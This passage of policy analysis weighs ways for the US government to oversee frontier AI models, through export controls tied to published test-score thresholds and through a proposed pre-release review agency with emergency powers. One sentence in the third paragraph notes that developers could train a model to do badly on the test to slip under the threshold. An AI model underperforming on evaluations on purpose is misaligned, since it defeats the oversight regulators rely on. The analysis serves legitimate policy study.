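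BIS could go further and control models that score above a published threshold on a test. The temporary 0Y521 class, which BIS used for geospatial software, would suit a technology that changes quickly. Unlike the June letter, a 0Y521 control would require the agreement of the Defense and State departments.

The class does not currently depend on technical thresholds. The law firm Arent Fox says that BIS does not choose items by "a classification of the item's technical characteristics". But BIS still has to describe the item, and a test score would describe a model's abilities better than an operation count.

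Suppose the entry covered any model that, with its safeguards off, could cross the simulated network from the Kimi K3 test in at least five of ten attempts. Based on the results of that test, it would cover the best closed models but not Kimi K3. But ten attempts are too few for a legal threshold. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time in the long run has about a 37 percent chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts. Requiring at least 50 successes in 100 attempts would reduce that chance to about 3 percent.

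A published threshold would give developers the certainty they lacked in June. It would also let them aim just below it or train a model to do badly on the test. BIS could reduce this risk by publishing the type of task and the passing score while keeping the exact tasks secret. The entry would still be an export control, so it would not cover published weights, American users or, perhaps, online customers.

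Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency, built around CAISI, whose authority would not depend on an export. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release and publish unclassified findings. A narrow bypass might lead to a repair and monitoring, while a more serious one could lead to temporary limits on who may use the model. The agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats. The government would have the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

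When someone reported an urgent threat, as Amazon did, the agency would have 72 hours to review the claim and could then impose a temporary order. Independent validation and a written decision would have to follow within 30 days. Under this schedule, a shutdown based on incomplete evidence could still last 18 days, as the June restriction did. The main improvement would have been that the agency had to examine Amazon's claim before acting and had milder remedies available.

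Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would compare the claim with results from its earlier review. This is plausible for hacking, where government testers already have benchmarks, but much less plausible for targeting or electronic warfare, unless the agency has tested the model on those tasks beforehand.

Critics worry that industry or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary already set off a worldwide shutdown in June. Rasser proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, public funding and several competing outside evaluators. The criticism of the June process is fair, but a new agency would still depend on Congress for its budget and on developers for much of its expertise.

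Unlike an export license, a review before release could cover an open-weight model while there is still time to stop its publication. A power to block publication would probably face a First Amendment challenge, but the government would at least have test results to offer in its defense. A review limited to frontier models would miss small military systems such as the ship detector.
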